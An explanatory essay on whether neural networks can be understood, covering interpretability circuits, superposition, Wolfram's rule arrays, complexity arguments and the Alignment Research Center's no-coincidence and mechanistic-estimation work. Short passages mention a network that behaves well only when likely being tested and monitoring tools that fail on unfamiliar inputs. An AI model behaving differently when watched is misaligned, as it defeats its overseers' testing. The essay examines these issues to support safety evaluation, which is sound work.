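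The network improved suddenly, but the circular method behind the improvement had been forming for thousands of passes while the network still relied on what it had memorised. The training also pushed all the weights towards zero, which gradually removed the memorised answers. Without that pressure or something similar, the network never learned to add.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how small steps can find such a method. In the paper's somewhat simpler networks, every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest, until the neuron uses only that one. A single neuron's output is a noisy indication of the answer, but neurons that share a frequency become spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels out, as in a majority vote. Each neuron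 can improve a little at a time, which isn't possible with a parity of many bits. Most of the proofs are for neurons that square their inputs, but the experiments used the more common kind that replaces negative numbers with zero.

An explanation of one network may not fit another that gives the same answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which networks trained with different settings learned different internal methods for computing the same sums.

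### Circuits in language models

Researchers look for similar explanations of parts of large language models, which they call mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a common comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program, the version a computer runs, which has lost most of its names and comments. A feature is something the network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or the idea of Texas. A circuit is a small set of connected features that does a particular job.

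Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find features by examining neurons one at a time. One reason is that a network can store more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature is a different pair of activation values.

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.866 |
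| C | −0.5 | −0.866 |

A later layer can detect a feature by multiplying the neurons' values by that feature's row, adding the results and replacing negative numbers with zero. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1. So the arrangement works well as long as features rarely occur together. But the first neuron helps represent all three features, and anyone who studies only that neuron will find its behaviour confusing.

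In March 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a way around this. They trained a more readable substitute for part of a language model. It has millions of units, each of which is rarely active and mostly corresponds to one feature. They then traced which features contributed to the model's next token. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". For the sum 36 + 59, one group of features computed the approximate total, while another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9.

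These explanations covered only part of what the model did. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time, and the team said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Aryaman Arora and colleagues later found that a substitute isn't always necessary. In work they presented in 2026, about a hundred ordinary neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

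There is no accepted figure for how much of a language model's behaviour people can now explain. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports that different methods use incompatible measures and that many behaviours remain unexplained.

### A codebase without names or authors

Both a large codebase and a large language model contain more than anyone could read. Reading the weights of a 100-billion-weight model at one per second would take more than 3,000 years. The model is also harder to work with than the codebase in other ways.

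| | Large codebase | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Millions of lines | Billions of weights |
| Names | Most functions and variables have one | The weights have none |
| Divisions | Programmers divide the code into modules with interfaces | The network has layers, but circuits often cross them |
| Shared parts | A variable usually has one job | A neuron often helps to represent several features |
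| Reasons | Authors may remember them or have written them down | Nobody decided on the individual weights |

Peter Naur thought that a program dies when the people who understand it leave. Not even the developers of a language model have ever had that kind of understanding of its weights.

One advantage of networks is that researchers can experiment on them freely. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since anyone running it can record every weight at every step, and identifies complexity as the main obstacle. Researchers can also change any value inside a network and run it again, as Ameisen and colleagues did in the Texas experiment.

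*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can explain many parts of a network correctly and still not understand the whole if they divided it up badly. Large codebases have the same problem. However, programmers try to limit how much the parts depend on one another, and ordinary training does little to encourage this in a network. Some researchers therefore train networks in which most weights are zero, so that fewer parts interact. According to Barez and colleagues, this makes a network less accurate, though making it larger can compensate.

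### Where current explanations stop

Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token. If tracing and interpreting each circuit took a person two hours, explaining a thousand-token answer would take a year of full-time work and yield a thousand separate explanations. Researchers are automating much of this, but a person or system still has to combine the explanations into an account of why the model produced the argument it did.

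The review lists several other limits:

- A circuit may be one of several that contribute to the same behaviour, and it is hard to tell whether researchers have found them all.
- A substitute model can produce the same outputs by a different method, so some of the features and circuits found in it may not exist in the original.
- Several explanations may fit the same experiments, and some of a network's concepts may have no equivalent in human language.
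- Detailed methods can require more computation than is practical for the largest models.
- Knowing which part of a network causes a behaviour doesn't guarantee that changing it will control the behaviour.
- Tools that use a network's internal values to monitor or steer it can become much less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

The last problem resembles what happened to Ariane 5 on its new flight path. The review describes all of these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

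So far, researchers have found some parts of trained networks with identifiable jobs, and changing those parts has had the effects they predicted. This shows that networks contain some understandable structure, but not that everything a network does can be explained this way. The published examples are also a biased sample, since researchers tend to choose tasks that seem tractable and write about the circuits they managed to understand.

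Some trained networks almost certainly have no short explanation. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave every picture in a standard collection a random label. Networks didn't take much longer to memorise these labels than the correct ones. The collection has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories, so the random labels amount to about 166,000 bits with no pattern to find. Any full account of how such a network classifies those pictures has to include something about as long as the list of labels. The network would still be unlike `antihydra`, because we could look up every answer once we had the list. A language model must also memorise many arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, which no theory can shorten.

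But a network can also look patternless when it isn't. After the success with addition, researchers examined networks that multiply numbers modulo 113. These seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested that multiplication needed a different and less understandable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the earlier analysis had used the wrong mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition with a kind of logarithm. With 7 in place of 113, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

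| Power of 3 | $3^0$ | $3^1$ | $3^2$ | $3^3$ | $3^4$ | $3^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 6 modulo 7, we write them as powers of 3 and add their exponents, 4 and 3, to get 7. The remainders repeat every six powers, so $3^7$ leaves the same remainder as $3^1$, which is 3. This is correct because 24 is 3 more than a multiple of 7. When the analysis arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remained, which showed that the network was adding exponents on a circle.

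## Does every trained network have an explanation, and could a person hold it?

The multiplication network looked patternless, but its explanation fits in a paragraph. Other networks may have explanations that nobody can find, or that are too long for anyone to take in. People who argue about whether we can understand neural networks often have different cases in mind.

### Solutions that happen to work

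Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* that training usually picks out a complicated computation that happens to give the right results, with no mechanism that anyone could describe. He bases this on experiments with systems simple enough to draw in full. One is the rule array, a cellular automaton in which each cell can follow either of two rules at each step. The choices of rule correspond to a network's weights. To train an array, Wolfram changes one choice at random, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats.

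In one task, the pattern that grows from a single black cell had to last exactly 50 steps, using Rules 4 and 146. Training managed this easily, and different runs found different solutions. A few were simple, but in most of them Wolfram could see no mechanism. Yet we can design a very simple solution by hand. Rule 4 keeps a lone black cell black forever, while Rule 146 turns it white. We can therefore end the pattern whenever we like by using Rule 146 in one place and Rule 4 everywhere else. Here it ends at step 3:

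```
step   rule for each cell     pattern
0                             ..#..
1      4   4   4   4   4      ..#..
2      4   4   4   4   4      ..#..
3      4   4  146  4   4      .....
```

Random changes normally miss this solution. Wolfram also compared trained arrays for logic functions with ones he designed by ordinary engineering, which were easier to follow but considerably larger. He concludes that if we insisted on understandable networks, we would probably lose much of what makes machine learning successful.

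These experiments show that training can settle on a messy solution when a tidy one exists. They are weaker evidence about large networks, partly because the result depends on how an array is trained. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the best available change, he got a slow but orderly solution to the lifetime task, though the same method got stuck on a harder one. Gradient descent, which works differently, found the circular method for addition. Wolfram also judged mostly by looking at pictures, a test the multiplication network would have failed too. He expects the trained arrays to be computationally irreducible but doesn't prove it.

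Evidence from much larger networks points the other way. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. In InceptionV1, an image network that researchers studied early on, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames the network's design and weak tools for studying it. In a better-designed network of the same size, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, someone who knew what each neuron responds to might still not understand the whole network.

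Wolfram allows for "pockets of computational reducibility", parts of a system's behaviour that have a simple description, but he doubts that these will be the parts we care about. So the disagreement is largely about how much of a network's useful behaviour has such a description, and we can't learn that from rule arrays.

### How long an explanation has to be

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the network. Let $K(f)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $f$. Rao's complexity gap theorem says that, for some constant $c$,

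$$\text{if } K(g)<K(f)-c,\ \text{ then } g(x)\ne f(x)\ \text{ for some input } x.$$

If $K(f)$ is greater than $K(g)$, then $g$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input. Otherwise, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, and $K(f)$ could not be greater than $K(g)$.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to. $K(f)$ measures the complexity of what the network does, which has little to do with how many weights it has. For example, one line of code gives almost exactly the same answers as the network that adds modulo 113. We can also reproduce any network by running its training again with the same data and random numbers. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, with no training data. A short program and a random seed are therefore enough to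 specify everything about AlphaZero, but that program doesn't explain how it chooses a move.

The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation fails on at least one input. For example, the function `door` returns "open" for a word with a certain SHA-256 hash and "closed" for anything else. The explanation "always returns closed" saves the 256 bits of the hash and is wrong about roughly one word in $2^{256}$. That error rarely matters in ordinary use, but it would mislead somebody checking whether the program has a secret way in, because the explanation is wrong about exactly the words that open the door.

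Simplifying an explanation loses more accuracy when the function has no pattern. Rao's calculation shows that, for a random yes-or-no function, any explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table of answers gets at least a quarter of them wrong. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which can't be right, because a program that stores three-quarters of the table and guesses the rest will be wrong only about an eighth of the time.

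For smooth functions, Rao divides the range of each input into equal parts and lists one value for every combination. With ten parts, two inputs need 100 values and ten inputs need ten billion. That many values is enough for any function of a given smoothness, but a function with a pattern may need far fewer. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for a limited range of inputs. Most circuits that researchers have found in language models are limited in this way.

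### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about large language models (LLMs). Its argument compares them with expert systems, which dominated AI research in the 1980s. Developers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Cheng argues that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of human-readable rules describing what it does on every input, and that such a set is equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so the rules must leave something out, and Cheng concludes that what they leave out is the valuable part.

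The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. At first the term covers any program made of readable rules, but the historical evidence is about rules that people managed to write down after interviewing specialists. The failure of those rules suggests that specialists can't say everything they know, but adequate rules could still exist. A model's weights, together with the instructions for multiplying and adding them, are a complete set of rules for that model, and anyone can read any one of them. This set is exactly as capable as the model, so not every readable set of rules is weaker.

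Cheng could reply that a person has to be able to take in the whole set. The argument would then show at most that nobody can take in all of a language model at once, which is also true of the Linux kernel. It still wouldn't follow that the valuable abilities are the ones left unexplained, because an incomplete explanation might omit only some memorised birthdays and a few odd mistakes.

Cheng's second argument is about skills in which everything depends on everything else. In an ancient Chinese parable, the butcher Cook Ding adjusts the angle of his wrist to the gap between the bones. That gap changes with the depth of the blade, which depends on how hard he has pressed. Cheng thinks that no list of separate rules, however long, could capture this. But equations can describe quantities that depend on one another, as the sines and cosines do for the addition network. Networks don't need perfectly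 continuous numbers either. Wolfram found that his networks still worked when he rounded their weights to a limited set of values.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a system of axioms can prove. It doesn't stop a system from describing itself, so it doesn't stop a language model from explaining itself, although Cheng suggests it does. Cheng still thinks partial explanations are worth having, and recommends restricting what AI systems can access instead of waiting for complete explanations.

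### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a principle that supports the opposite expectation. He thinks that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, most mathematicians believe that the digit 3 makes up a tenth of the digits of π, though nobody has proved it. If it made up 11% instead, they would expect somebody to find out why.

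The reason doesn't have to be a proof. Up to 100, there are 13 primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and only 11 that leave 1, and the first group stays ahead most of the time as you count higher. Mathematicians' informal explanation is roughly that the squares of odd primes all leave 1, and they use up some of the share that would otherwise go to primes that leave 1.

*A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization, applies this to neural networks. A trained language model predicts text far better than a network with random weights, and ARC believes that something about the structure of the weights must explain this. Like the argument that Antihydra runs forever, ARC's estimates start by assuming that no unknown structure interferes. ARC adds that when such an estimate is badly wrong, there is always some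 structure we could point to and use to correct it.

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) measures how good an explanation is by counting bits of surprise. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which returns TRUE for all 256 input combinations. If we expected each result to be a coin toss, the total would be 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, so once we know this, the surprise falls to $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits, per result. If we also know that the lower half of the circuit computes the opposite of the upper half, no surprise remains, because one of the two halves is always TRUE.

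| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The two halves are opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The 23 bits account for the last gate and for 22 matches between the halves, any of which could have come out differently. By this measure, a table of answers is a good enough explanation for a network that has memorised random labels, because no shorter explanation exists.

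### A conjecture about circuits

A principle about outrageous coincidences is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC made a precise conjecture about reversible circuits that take and return $3n$ bits. Every gate in a reversible circuit can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit $C$ has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

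It would be extraordinary for this to happen by chance. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit shuffled all the possible strings at random, each of these inputs would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output with the same ending. The chance that none of them does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n=10$, we would expect about 1,000 of the million or so inputs to give such an output, and the chance of none is about 1 in $10^{445}$. Some circuits have property $P$ anyway, such as one that inverts every bit, so zeros at the end always become ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property $P$ has some structure that accounts for it, as this one does.

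More exactly, ARC conjectures that there is a fast program, the verifier, that reads a circuit and an extra text called an advice string. For every circuit with property $P$, some reasonably short advice string makes the verifier accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice string does. ("Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length are bounded by a power of the circuit's size.) The advice string is the explanation. The second condition rules out a verifier that accepts everything.

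ARC first considered circuits that always return 1, but a verifier could check those fairly well by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Random testing doesn't work for property $P$. With $n=100$, a tester would need to try about $10^{30}$ suitable inputs on a typical circuit to find one whose output ends in 100 zeros, so a modest number of tests would look the same whether or not the circuit had the property.

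A verifier that never accepted a circuit without property $P$ would be checking proofs, which is why ARC asks for only 99%. Suppose we have a list of conditions on $n$ yes-or-no choices. We can build a circuit that takes three groups of $n$ bits, with the first group representing the choices. The circuit flips every bit in the third group if the choices break any condition, and otherwise changes nothing. An input ending in $n$ zeros therefore produces an output ending in $n$ zeros exactly when its choices satisfy every condition. So the circuit has property $P$ exactly when no combination of choices satisfies them all.

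If some combination works, that combination is short evidence that anyone can check. A problem belongs to the class NP if its "yes" answers always have evidence like this, and to coNP if its "no" answers always do. Whenever no combination works, a perfect verifier would provide short evidence of that. NP and coNP would then be the same class, and most computer scientists believe they are not.

Some mistakes also seem unavoidable. Suppose a circuit ignores its first $n$ bits and scrambles the rest with no pattern. By the same estimate, it has about a 37% chance of having property $P$ by luck. The verifier has to accept the lucky circuits, and if nothing distinguishes them from the unlucky ones, it will accept those as well. But such circuits are a tiny fraction of random ones. The 99% figure may not matter much, because *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that,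 with one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

If the conjecture is true, ARC thinks it is probably independent of the usual axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property $P$ by chance. If the conjecture turns out false for an interesting reason, ARC says it may stop believing that neural networks are explainable in ARC's sense.

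### Estimating what sampling would never see

ARC wants explanations because it wants to know how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. The obvious method is to run the system on many random inputs and count, but this fails if the catastrophe is rare. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) imagines a detector that raises an alarm only if an output meets three conditions. Suppose that each condition is true for one output in a million, and that we know from the structure of the system that they are independent. The chance of an alarm is then

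$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

We would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see this happen once, or more than 30,000 years at a million runs per second. But we can roughly estimate the probability of each condition separately from about a million runs, so all three take three seconds. Multiplying these estimates gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

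ARC drew its matching sampling principle from such cases. The principle is that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network, that we can use to estimate the network's average output. If we have time for $N$ runs of the network, the estimate must be at least as accurate as the average of $N$ random runs. ARC requires the explanation to work for questions chosen at random afterwards, so that it can't just contain the answer.

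The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Informally, it must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose we have reason to expect an average of 0, but the network returns 1 on 100 test inputs. Somebody relying on samples would guess that it nearly always returns 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 results but still expects an average of 0 on the rest, unless it has an explanation for a different average. This counterintuitive rule protects against a network that behaves well only when somebody is likely to be testing it.

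ARC has made the most progress with untrained networks. For example, if a single unit has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs vary independently along a standard bell curve, their weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. If the unit replaces negative results with zero, we can calculate its average output without trying any inputs, and it is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. In later layers the values are no longer independent or exactly bell-shaped, so a good estimate has to correct for this.

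Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, worked out these corrections for networks with random weights. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method's speed advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width of the layers. The proof covers polynomial operations at each unit, but the experiments mostly used the more common operation of replacing negative numbers with zero. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events, near 1 in 570,000, to within 30%, using as much computation as about 5,700 samples, which would most likely contain no such event.

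Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports similar methods for other random problems, such as estimating how many combinations of choices satisfy a random list of conditions. Most of these methods perform about as well as sampling, but the one for the permanent of a random matrix still does worse.

Trained networks are harder to explain than random ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares explaining them to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC doesn't yet know how to do this. In June 2026, ARC's Michael Winer wrote that its ideas about finding structure were half-baked because it didn't fully understand even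 one non-trivial example. He added that it would be a "huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find one.

So the principle is still mostly a hope. Wu and colleagues point out that it is a bold one, because it would imply that we could predict how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies.

### Finding an explanation

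An explanation can exist and still be infeasible to find. Suppose somebody obfuscates the circuit that inverts every bit, so that nobody can tell how it works. A short explanation still exists, because the maker could write down the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it. A verifier could check this explanation by repeating the scrambling and comparing the results. But a reader who has only the scrambled circuit may have no practical way to recover the explanation. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues have proposed obfuscating programs in roughly this way, by making many small random changes to a reversible circuit. Whether it works depends on an unproved assumption about random circuits, which builds on a conjecture by Gowers.

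Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, but Winer worries that it could produce weights that are just as hard to analyse. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record structure as it forms. Under a second version of the matching sampling principle, every training method has an explaining method that takes at most a constant factor longer. If the two took equally long, producing a network with an explanation would take twice as much computing time as training alone. This method wouldn't help people who downloaded only the finished weights, because they would have no record of the training.

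### Could a person hold it?

Here are four cases in which the answers about existence, finding and grasping come apart:

| Case | Does a short explanation exist? | Can anyone find it? | Could a person grasp it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that adds modulo 113 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obfuscated circuit that inverts every bit | Yes | Perhaps only its maker | Yes, once told |
| Network that memorised random labels | No, only the list of labels | Yes | One label at a time |
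| Large language model | Nobody knows, but ARC expects one no longer than the network | Not so far | Perhaps not |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that neural networks generally contain structures far too complex for people to understand fully. It expects explanations of these networks to be written in a formal language, and they may be as long as the network and just as unreadable. ARC intends them for a program, not a person. The program would use them to estimate how often the network does something dangerous, and developers would train the network to lower that estimate.

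Somebody with such an estimate would know something about the network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs, which testing alone can't provide. Programmers would call this black-box understanding. It could be enough to decide whether to release a system, but not to explain why the system fails. People would also have to trust whatever produced the explanation, because ARC doesn't require the estimating program to check that the explanation is accurate.
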